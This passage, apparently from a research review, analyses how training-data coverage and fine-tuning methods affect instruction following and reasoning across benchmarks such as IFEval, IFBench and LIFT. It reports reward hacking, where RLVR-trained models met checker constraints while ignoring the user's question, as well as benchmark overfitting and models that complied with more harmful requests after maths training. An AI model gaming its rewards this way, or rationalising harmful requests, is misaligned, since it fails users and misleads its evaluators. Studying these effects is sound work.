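In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) come closest to a clean test. They collected 117,000 requests and replaced all the original answers with new ones written by a single language model. They then built datasets of equal size but with different numbers of topics or tags, and trained Llama 2 7B on each. The scores come from a second comparison between models, and a score of 50 means that a model's answers are as good as those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples. The table gives the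 rise in score from the least to the most varied dataset, based on a straight line fitted to the results.

| Examples in each dataset | More topics | More tags |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.4 points | 4.9 points |
| 20,000 | 1.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 30,000 | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |

Coverage helped in every case, but the effect was modest and shrank as the datasets grew. Tags made more difference than topics, which supports using measures that describe what a request asks for. Varying the vocabulary of the answers had a larger effect still, up to 10 points, but Li and colleagues found no clear benefit when they counted whole words instead of tokens.

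The model that judged the test answers had also written the training data, so it may have favoured models that imitated it well, although its verdicts rarely contradicted those of GPT-4 Turbo. The scores also average AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard results, which could hide a weak skill.

### Reasoning, languages and behaviour in five datasets

Counts for each kind of example are more useful than a single coverage score, which doesn't show which skills a dataset lacks. Developers of recent datasets often publish these counts. The table gives rounded figures for two older task collections, the supervised data for two open model families from the Allen Institute for AI (Tülu 3 and Olmo 3), and Infinity Instruct Subject.

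| Dataset | Size | Reasoning | Languages | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions (2022) | 1,616 tasks | No comparable count | 576 tasks not in English | No comparable count |
| Flan (2022) | 1,836 tasks | 9 tasks with written-out reasoning | No comparable count | No comparable count |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 939,000 examples | 334,000 in mathematics | 100,000 from a multilingual collection | 111,000 on safety and declining requests |
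| Olmo 3 Think, 7B (2025) | 2.27 million examples | 753,000 in mathematics | 99,000 from a multilingual collection | 90,000 on safety and declining requests |
| Infinity Instruct Subject (2026) | 1.46 million examples | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The counts are of tasks for the older collections and of examples for the newer ones, so the rows aren't directly comparable. A task can have thousands of examples or only a few. The reasoning column is also incomplete for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 because it includes only mathematics, which is one kind of reasoning.

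Mathematics makes up about a third of the data for both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. The multilingual share falls from 11% in Tülu 3 to 4% in Olmo 3, and the safety share from 12% to 4%, mostly because the total more than doubled, though both categories also shrank slightly. A smaller share doesn't necessarily make a model worse, since 90,000 examples may be enough to teach it when to decline a request.

Even these counts leave out how the categories overlap, so they don't show how many of Tülu 3's mathematics problems are in Swahili.

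## Training experiments on instruction following and imitation

Counting the skills in a training set doesn't show which of them a model learns. In several experiments that tested skills both inside and outside the training data, models looked much better on one kind of test but improved little or not at all on others.

### Models that imitated ChatGPT

In early 2023, many developers trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT, and some reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Most of the training data was ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. The users' requests varied much more in wording than those in Super-NaturalInstructions and included programming and many languages.

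About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the training did not improve accuracy on MMLU, on the factual questions in Natural Questions or on the programming tasks in HumanEval, even with more data of the same kind, and in some cases accuracy fell.

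Gudibande and colleagues attribute the difference to style. The models had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss the errors. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model were asked to explain how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. Both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly right and the imitation model's was completely wrong.

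The human comparison also had a coverage gap. The researchers had removed requests about programming and requests in other languages because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably. The 70% figure therefore couldn't reflect the models' weakness in programming, even if a programmer would have noticed it easily.

A much smaller dataset that targeted one task worked better. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs modeled on ten from Natural Questions. Training on these raised accuracy on Natural Questions to near ChatGPT's level. Some of that gain may have come from learning to give short answers rather than from learning facts. The team suspected that training on long conversations had lowered some benchmark scores for a similar reason.

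### What changed after 2023

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from better underlying models than from imitating ChatGPT. Later work has shown that fine-tuning can also improve difficult skills, given enough examples of them. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the mathematics in their SFT data. Removing the mathematics lowered the score from 31.5% to 23.5% on the MATH benchmark and from 32.3% to 23.3% on DeepMind Mathematics, whose results the team had not looked at while choosing the data.

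Turning an ordinary chat model into a reasoning model by SFT alone takes about 800,000 carefully chosen examples, according to results from the Chinese company DeepSeek cited in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025). RLVR is an alternative that doesn't require a stronger model to imitate, but it allows a different kind of narrow training, in which the model learns to satisfy the checking program and little else.

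### The 25 constraints in IFEval and the 58 in IFBench

Instruction following is a good place to look for this problem because the most popular test of it, IFEval (2023), covers only 25 types of constraint. Constraints are rules that IFEval adds to ordinary requests and checks with a program. Developers often write training data for these same 25 types.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built a second test, IFBench, from constraints that IFEval doesn't contain. They collected ideas for constraints from language-model users, wrote others themselves, and kept those that a program could check. They then added the constraints to real, unpublished user requests, and human annotators checked that each constraint made sense with its request. The IFEval example below comes from *SEIF* (2026).

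| | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Types of constraint | 25 | 58 |
| Prompts | about 500 | 300 |
| Most constraints in one prompt | 3 | 2 |
| Example | Write more than 400 words | Use two statements for every question |

Pyatkin and colleagues also wrote 29 constraints for training, called IFTrain. They combined these with IFEval's 25, attached them to tens of thousands of requests, and used RLVR to reward answers that obeyed the constraints. They started with a version of Tülu 3 8B that had been through SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

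| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The paper's introduction instead starts its comparison from the finished Tülu 3 model, which scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench, and gives the IFBench score after training as 45.9. That last number may be a mistake, because the paper's detailed results list 45.9 as the score of a different model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, after the same kind of training.

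The model's average of 25.5 on IFBench before training hid much weaker skills. The model followed 45.3% of constraints on counting, but only 13.3% of those on sentences and 7.0% of those on words, such as using only words whose length is a prime number. Training raised the share for words to 48.1%.

### Obeying the rule and ignoring the request

The AlpacaEval score fell by 12 points because the programs check only the constraints, so a model can earn the full reward without doing what the user asked. In one case, the user asked for the price that would maximise a flower shop's profit, and wanted an answer of at least 972 words that included certain keywords and highlighted several passages. The model repeated the keywords in bold and never mentioned flowers.

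Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this with a second model that scores how good an answer is in general. If V is the reward for obeying the constraints and S is the second model's score, the new reward is:

- V + 1 if V is above zero and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above zero and S is 7 or less
- V if V is zero or less

An answer that follows the rules but ignores the question now receives a lower reward than one that does both. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, and IFEval still reached 86.1. But IFBench fell to 30, leaving less than five points of the original 19-point gain. Much of that gain may have depended on ignoring the request, although the two training runs also differed in other settings.

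### Unfamiliar numbers and missing categories

Several smaller experiments tested what a model learns from training on a constraint. In one, every training run used all 29 IFTrain constraints plus between 5 and 25 of the IFEval types. Including all 25 gave the best IFEval score, but the number included had less effect on the IFBench score.

Another experiment kept the constraint types the same and changed the numbers in them. For the constraint on the maximum number of sentences in an answer, the training prompts used limits of 20 to 40, and the test used limits of 1 to 20. Models trained this way consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the same range as the test. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's range did about as well as those trained on the same range, and often better.

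This is evidence that the models learned something less general than "count the sentences". But a model can easily obey a limit of 40 sentences by accident, so the models may have learned very little from those training prompts.

The team also removed whole categories of constraint from training. IFEval scores fell most without the constraints on length or keywords. They barely changed without those on capital letters or on recognisable formats such as bullet points, where the model still reached 89.65. This is weak evidence that the last two skills transfer from other constraints, because the starting model already obeyed 94.2% of the format constraints and 82.9% of those on capitals, compared with 68.6% for length, so it had less to learn. The results are also for IFEval as a whole, and a category with few items can't change the total much.

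Training on more varied constraints generally helped. So did putting up to five or six constraints in one prompt, even though neither test uses more than three. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) also suggests that coverage matters for instruction following, and that it matters more than quality. Selecting a smaller, better subset of a general training set improved other skills but not IFEval scores, which were highest with the full data. However, the full data was also larger, so either coverage or size could be the reason.

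IFBench's test constraints overlap with the training constraints slightly more than its description implies. Both published lists include a rule that places a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. A few other pairs are similar, such as a rule that requires one palindrome in training and ten in the test. One duplicate among 58 types can't account for a 19-point gain, but the near-duplicates make it harder to tell how far the skill generalized.

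### Overfitting or a harder test?

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two benchmarks that most models overfit IFEval, meaning they have learned its particular constraints instead of the general skill. The gap alone is weak evidence for this, because the team deliberately chose challenging constraints for IFBench. Using only words of prime length is harder than writing 400 words, even for someone who has practised neither, so a model with no special training for either test would probably still do worse on IFBench.

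Researchers need to change the training and keep the tests fixed to separate novelty from difficulty. Lambert and colleagues had done this a year earlier with IFEval-OOD, a 52-constraint forerunner of IFBench. They trained one model on their full SFT mix and another on the same mix without the "persona" data, which are synthetic examples that target precise instruction following, mathematics and code.

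| Training data | IFEval | IFEval-OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 72.8 | 17.6 | 55.2 |
| Without persona data | 53.6 | 18.0 | 35.6 |

The persona data added 19 points on IFEval and nothing on the new constraints in IFEval-OOD. Both models were scored on the same two tests, so difficulty can't explain why only the IFEval score rose. IFEval-OOD wasn't too hard for the model to improve on, since later stages of training raised the score to 24.3. But even without the persona data, there was a gap of about 36 points between the two tests. By this estimate, training on familiar constraints accounts for a little over a third of the full gap, and most of the rest is probably difficulty. The estimate comes from one small model, whose other training data may also have included IFEval-style rules.

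Pyatkin and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with DPO, using the same prompts and starting from the same Tülu 3 checkpoint. Reinforcement learning beat DPO by ten points on IFEval (89.65 against 79.67), but by only 1.3 points on IFBench (30.6 against 29.3). Overfitting would produce an advantage like this, which almost disappears on new constraints.

So the overfitting claim is partly right. Models do learn particular constraints, but the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores greatly overstates how much they do this.

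### Gains on unseen constraints

Qin and colleagues report a more encouraging result with RAIF, a method that uses reinforcement learning to make models reason about complicated instructions before answering. Programs check rules about form, and a language model judges the rest, such as whether the tone is right. The training also includes mathematics problems and skips instructions for which reasoning doesn't yet lead to a better answer.

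Qin and colleagues tested six small models on IFBench, which they had not used in training. All six improved, and the team concludes that RAIF doesn't overfit IFEval. The changes below are in points.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.4 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 1.5B | +21.6 | +2.5 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | +13.9 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −2.8 | +1.3 |
| Ministral 8B | +13.1 | +5.8 |
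| DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | +10.5 | +6.3 |

With 300 prompts and a score near 30%, the margin of error is about five points, so most of the individual gains could be chance. It is more convincing that all six models improved, which would happen only once in 64 times if gains and losses were equally likely. The skill probably carried over only partly, because four of the models gained between 10 and 22 points on IFEval and much less on IFBench. The two Qwen2.5 models best support RAIF's claim, since they improved slightly on IFBench's new constraints without improving on IFEval.

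Qin and colleagues contrast this with Tülu 3, which they say got worse on IFBench after RLVR. In the published scores, however, Tülu 3 8B improved during RLVR, from 25.5 to 28.9 on IFBench and from 23.9 to 24.3 on IFEval-OOD.

Their experiments also include a modern version of the imitation result. They used SFT to make Ministral 8B copy a stronger model's reasoning. Its IFEval score rose by nine points, which would have looked like a success on its own, but its average over seven instruction-following benchmarks fell by nine points and its IFBench score fell by five.

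### Scores in 2026 and newer tests

In 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* now lists Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from its Intelligence Index because it no longer distinguished the best models from one another.

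The scores alone don't show how much of this progress is general. IFBench's constraints, the programs that check them, and IFTrain are all public, so developers can practise for this test as they did for IFEval. Special training can make a small model look strong on IFBench. *STAIF* (2026) reports an average of 52.7% for a version of Tülu 3 8B, compared with 46.4% for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5.

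*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, October 2026) tests more of what people want from an answer. Models write a document from an outline, with separate constraints for each section. In a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section has to explain where the event came from and why it matters, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and be in German. Programs check the word count and the language, and another language model judges the content. An answer scores close to zero if it meets every formatting rule but doesn't discuss ice hockey.

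The benchmark, LIFT-Bench, has 784 tasks. Most have an outline, but the "flat" ones have no sections, and every constraint applies to the whole text, as in IFEval. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | With an outline | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, scores the same as GPT-5.5 on the flat tasks but 37 points lower on the others. A buyer who relied on a test in the older format would see no difference between the two models. Small differences in the table are less reliable, because the model that judges content agrees only moderately with human judges (F1 of 0.73).

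Goldstein and colleagues also made a training set, LIFT-Train, and compared it with IFTrain by training Qwen2.5 7B on each. The table gives the change in points.

| Test | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

This comparison separates novelty from difficulty better than any other because each training set serves as a check on the other. The model was able to improve on both IFBench and LIFT-Bench, but it improved greatly only on the one that resembled its training data. Someone who had only one of these results could report a gain in instruction following of either 16 points, from IFBench, or 40, from LIFT-Bench.

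Training on LIFT-Train raised scores by only 0.9 and 0.3 points on the last two tests, which use instructions written by people and resemble neither training set. Goldstein and colleagues treat these gains as a sign that LIFT-Train teaches something more general, but the gains are too small to support that. LIFT-Train did not, however, cause the damage that IFTrain did. Training on IFTrain shortened the model's typical answer from 114 words to 28.5, and some answers contained only the required words. LIFT-Train didn't have this effect, even in a version made up entirely of flat tasks.

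Constraints can also be easy because a model would have obeyed them anyway. *Harness-IF* (2026) tests 12 models as programming agents on rules that fit their usual habits and rules that go against them. Every model did worse on the second kind, so an average over both overstates how well a model obeys a user who wants something unusual.

### Tests that developers don't look at

Developers can guard against these mistakes by setting some tests aside. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used a development suite to decide on data and training methods, and kept a separate unseen suite that covered the same skills except safety. They didn't look at the unseen scores until the models were finished.

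The unseen tests may be harder, so it is more useful to check whether a change that raised one score also raised the other. The table shows how many points Tülu 3 8B's scores changed between the end of SFT and the finished model.

| Skill | Development test | Unseen test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU: +2.3 | GPQA: +3.8 |
| Reasoning | BBH: −1.9 | AGIEval: +3.1 |
| Mathematics | MATH: +12.2 | DeepMind Mathematics: +3.1 |
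| Coding | HumanEval: −2.3 | BigCodeBench: −4.1 |
| Following instructions | IFEval: +9.6 | IFEval-OOD: +6.7 |

Most of the improvement in following instructions carried over to the unseen suite, unlike the improvement from the persona data. Only a quarter of the improvement in mathematics did. Lambert and colleagues attribute this mainly to format. The expected answers in MATH are often in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and the model kept using it in DeepMind Mathematics, where it disrupted the reasoning and caused scoring errors. Without the unseen suite, a habit that suited one test would have looked like an improvement in mathematics.

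The average score on an unseen suite can also hide a weakness. Of the five SFT mixes that Lambert and colleagues compared, the full mix had the highest average on the unseen tests, 29.9, but tied for the lowest score on IFEval-OOD. The team spotted the overfitting because they also compared the tests skill by skill.

Whether a test counts as unseen depends on who is using it. BBH was in the development suite for Tülu 3, but *Olmo 3* (2025), from the same institute, lists it among four held-out benchmarks for a later family of models. Lambert and colleagues could confirm that tests were unseen only for their own models, because other developers may have trained on any of the public tests. Private test sets avoid that problem, and in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave them more weight in its index to prevent gaming. However, outsiders can't inspect private questions to see which skills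 are missing.

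## Training experiments on reasoning: does learning mathematics carry over?

Developers often teach models to reason with mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and they advertise the results on maths and coding tests. Someone who wants a model to plan deliveries or read contracts has to guess whether a higher maths score means it will do that work better. Correlations between scores don't isolate the effect of maths training, because most of the models compared learned many subjects at once. Researchers can get a clearer answer by training a model on one kind of reasoning and testing it on others.

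### The Transferability Index

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base using only maths questions. This open model had been through pretraining (learning to predict large amounts of text) but not instruction tuning. One version learned by SFT to copy worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The other was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

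To measure how far the gains carried over, they defined a Transferability Index:

relative gain = (score after training − score before) / score before

index = 100 × average relative gain on other tests / average relative gain on maths tests

If a model's maths score rises from 40% to 60%, the relative gain is 50%. If its coding score rises from 20% to 25%, the relative gain is 25%, and the index for coding is 50. A negative index means that the other skill got worse while maths improved.

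| Test | Before training | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

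SFT did nearly as well as reinforcement learning in maths and science, but it made programming worse and reduced the HaluEval score almost to zero. On the four tests that need little reasoning, the index was 29 for reinforcement learning and −41 for SFT. Huan and colleagues also calculated the index for more than 20 existing models, and it was consistently higher for those trained with reinforcement learning. Those models also differ in their data, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

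On tests of other reasoning, the index doesn't separate SFT from reinforcement learning. The published values are 68.6 and 79.6 respectively, but recalculating them from the published scores gives about 86 and 84. ACPBench accounts for most of both figures because the starting score there was so low that any improvement is a huge relative gain. Without ACPBench, the index is about 0 for SFT and 15 for reinforcement learning. A very small improvement at maths can also inflate the index, which is why a third version, trained on solutions without written-out thinking, has an index of 741.5.

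### SFT against reinforcement learning

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with maths data from the same source and added a second model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. The table shows the change in points.

| Test | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, reinforcement learning | Gemma, SFT | Gemma, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +48.7 | +18.8 | +5.5 | +2.5 |
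| GPQA | +13.7 | +4.9 | −5.3 | −2.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | −10.6 | +5.9 | −21.6 | +0.3 |
| ACPBench | +7.5 | +11.8 | −19.7 | −4.3 |
| Tool use | −26.8 | −8.2 | −34.0 | +9.3 |
| IFEval | −44.2 | −6.6 | −45.4 | −1.2 |

Reinforcement learning again did less damage, but its benefits depended on the model. Planning improved in Qwen and got worse in Gemma, and the reverse was true of tool use. The comparison isn't quite even, because Gemma had already been instruction-tuned and so had less room to improve.

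The repeat also casts doubt on the first study's planning result. Before training, Qwen scored 54.3% on ACPBench in the repeat but only 10.7% in the first study, while the scores after reinforcement learning were almost the same (66.1% and 65.4%). Much of the first study's 55-point gain therefore probably came from how its team tested the untrained model.

Answer format may also explain some of the worst SFT results. Both SFT models scored 0.0% on HaluEval, which asks for yes-or-no judgements. Guessing would get about half of them right, so the models must have failed to give answers the scoring program could read. That would still annoy a user, but it isn't evidence that the models forgot how to spot an invented fact.

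Longer training can change the result too. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long written-out reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model showed the familiar pattern of better maths and mixed results elsewhere. When they continued for eight passes, scores on several other tests fell at first, then recovered and ended above where they had started.

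| SFT data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Maths with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Countdown, with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| NuminaMath, a public set of maths solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |

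Countdown is a toy game of combining given numbers to reach a target. It teaches almost no mathematics, yet training on it raised a model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, by nearly 14 points. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned habits such as checking its work and abandoning a bad approach. Training on NuminaMath, which has far more varied problems, lowered the model's scores on every test shown, so the quality and form of the solutions mattered more than the range of topics.

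Weaker models gained little from the same maths data or got worse, even at maths. The trained models also complied with more harmful requests, a change that none of the reasoning tests would reveal. In some cases, their written reasoning first justified the request as educational.

Reinforcement learning also has the advantage of more data in most comparisons, because it typically samples several solutions to each question, while SFT gets one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, removed this difference for Qwen2.5-7B. Reinforcement learning on maths raised the model's average on twelve other tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per question did worse. SFT nearly matched reinforcement learning when given about 39,000 correct solutions, and matched it with 138,000 solutions, most of them wrong. The best mixture of solutions did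 better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of it came from the model that reinforcement learning had produced, so the method still depends on reinforcement learning.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also suggests that poor transfer after SFT may result from unfavourable training conditions. Reinforcement learning is still safer for a developer who doesn't test other skills, because the SFT runs that transferred poorly did much worse on those skills than the reinforcement learning runs did.

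### Five skills within reasoning

A maths score is an average over several skills. To find the speed of a block on a spring, a model has to recall the law of energy conservation (fact retrieval), follow the block's motion (simulation), do a calculation and check the units (diagnostic checking). In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) built separate tests for these four skills and for enumeration, which means listing every possible case.

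A later study tested the Qwen3-14B models from the original transfer study and smaller models trained in the same way. Skill profiles were fairly even after reinforcement learning but uneven after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In a 4-billion-parameter model, SFT roughly tripled the score for finding errors but lowered the scores for enumeration and simulation. The 14-billion-parameter SFT model got worse at calculation, simulation and fact retrieval on maths problems, although its MATH500 score rose.

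Bai and colleagues present the profiles as charts with few numbers, so some of the dips could be due to chance. An even profile isn't necessarily good, because a model that hardly changed would also keep the shape of its profile. Both methods transferred only weakly to tasks outside reasoning.

### Training on one domain at a time

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared six domains: maths, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time. The models improved at maths, code and science when trained on other domains, but improved at logic, simulation and table questions mainly when trained on data from the same domain.

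Even in maths and code, the easier tests gained most. Harder training problems could reduce transfer. When the team trained the smaller model on difficult maths problems instead of problems across the full range of difficulty, its AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming tasks, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

The team then trained a 32-billion-parameter model, GURU-32B, on all six domains and compared it with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a maths-focused model built from the same base.

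| Test | Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | GURU-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.5% | 34.9% |
| GPQA | 55.7% | 50.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 22.0% | 29.3% |
| Questions about tables (HiTab) | 63.3% | 82.0% |
| Zebra puzzles | 0.5% | 45.2% |

In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out a full arrangement, such as who lives in which house and owns which pet. The model that was much better at competition maths solved almost none of these puzzles. GURU-32B had been trained on such puzzles, so the gap is better evidence that models need practice on them than of which model reasons better in general.

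Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, looked at knowledge-heavy reasoning in law, finance and medicine. They first compared 18 existing models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the domains the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. The average gap between the two changes was 6 points, but a few extreme models account for much of it, and the median gap was about 2.5 points.

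One controlled experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems in maths, code or knowledge-heavy reasoning. Maths training helped with code, but both maths and code training lowered scores on knowledge-heavy questions. Training on knowledge-heavy questions lowered those scores too. The tests may depend on facts that such a small model doesn't know, in which case no kind of reasoning practice would help much. The experiment shows that gains in maths didn't carry over to knowledge-heavy questions, but it doesn't show that practice in law or medicine would have worked better.

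Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) found much more transfer using *REASONING GYM*, a collection of over 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. After training on algorithmic tasks, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by 29.1 points in algebra, from 23.8% to 52.9%, and by 22.3 points in geometry, from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8 points. Yet training on algebra raised games scores by only 0.8 points and lowered scores on ARC, a test of abstract patterns in grids, by 2.3 points.

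### Does the distance between domains explain the disagreement?

The results would be consistent with one another if skills carried over only between similar tasks. Algorithms and algebra both require exact, step-by-step procedures, while a legal question may depend on how one reads an ambiguous clause. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) gives an example from six social tasks. The largest gains from training on a different task were between two kinds of price negotiation, where training on one raised the score on the other from 0.17 to 0.49. Training on calendar scheduling lowered the score on one of the price negotiations from 0.32 to 0.17.

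Transfer is often stronger in one direction than the other, so the distance between two domains can't fully explain it. In Reasoning Gym, training on games improved algebra far more than training on algebra improved games. In *Breaking Barriers*, training on knowledge-heavy tasks raised maths scores, but training on maths lowered scores on knowledge-heavy tasks. Something about maths tests makes scores on them easy to raise by training on almost anything else.

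### Why MATH500 rises whatever the training

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this most clearly. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The logic problems are about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, similar to BBH's puzzle about Teressa and Kandi. The table gives the gains in points.

| Training domain | MATH500 | GPQA (science) | Logic | Puzzles |
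|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on liar-and-truth-teller puzzles raised the maths score almost as much as training on maths. In the last two columns, only a domain's own data made a large difference. Yang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data contained a lot of maths but few such puzzles, so almost any reasoning practice might bring out maths skills the model already had. Cheng, Hao and colleagues propose the same explanation for their six domains, though neither team measured what was in the pretraining data.

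Experiments with rewards that can't teach mathematics support the idea. Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qwen models got better at maths even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. The effect was much weaker in other model families, so results from Qwen, the starting point for most of the experiments here, may not generalise.

Some of the gain may come simply from giving usable answers more often. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored between 8% and 11% on GPQA, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. The maths-trained version scored 19.6%, which is still worse than guessing, and its nine-point gain therefore doesn't show that it got better at science. Maths scores also depend heavily on the test set-up. Three of the teams tested Qwen3-14B-Base on MATH500 before training it and got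 60.4%, 75.5% and 77.8%. That 17-point spread is nearly as large as the gain from puzzle training.

Other experiments have raised maths scores without training on maths problems. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) reports 37.5% on AIME 2024 after SFT on long general texts, compared with 42.5% for a mixture weighted towards maths. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained small models on code or science questions with guidance from a stronger model, and their maths improved too, though the gain may have come from the stronger model. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) found no such transfer between maths and code: models trained on one failed at the other. But some of those models had no pretraining, so they had little existing ability for the training to bring out.

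### Bringing out an old ability or learning a new one

Researchers try to tell the two apart by giving the model many attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on one try, its chance of solving it at least once in N tries is

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try will almost certainly solve it within 1,024 tries. If training raises the one-try score but not the score for 1,024 tries, the model has probably become more reliable at problems it could already solve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared both scores for Qwen3-14B-Base before and after reinforcement learning on maths.

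| Test | One try, before and after | 1,024 tries, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym task | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

Before training, the model could already solve nearly every MATH500 problem given enough tries, so the 14-point gain mostly reflects better reliability. With 1,024 tries, the AIME changes amount to two problems out of 30, in opposite directions. The BoxNet result looks more like new learning, even though this model had trained only on maths.

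A higher score when a model gets many tries at each problem doesn't prove that training gave it a new ability. If training raises the chance of success on each try from one in 5,000 to one in 500, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 tries rises from 19% to 87%, even though the model could already solve the problem. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also compared the approaches that the trained and untrained models took on 240 questions. The trained model used fewer approaches per question, and 12.7% of its answers took one that the untrained model hadn't used in 16 answers. This is weak evidence that those approaches were new, because an approach that a model takes 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

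The results on Zebra puzzles look more like new learning, because both GURU models solved puzzles that their base models couldn't solve in many tries. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model overtook its trained version at 64 tries, but the 32-billion-parameter base model never did. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on puzzles and raised its ceiling on a set of very hard maths problems from 16% to 36%. They attribute this to the puzzles teaching it small reasoning steps, which reinforcement learning then joined into longer chains. So training can probably both teach new skills and draw out existing ones, and the balance depends on how much the model knew at the start.

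### Larger models

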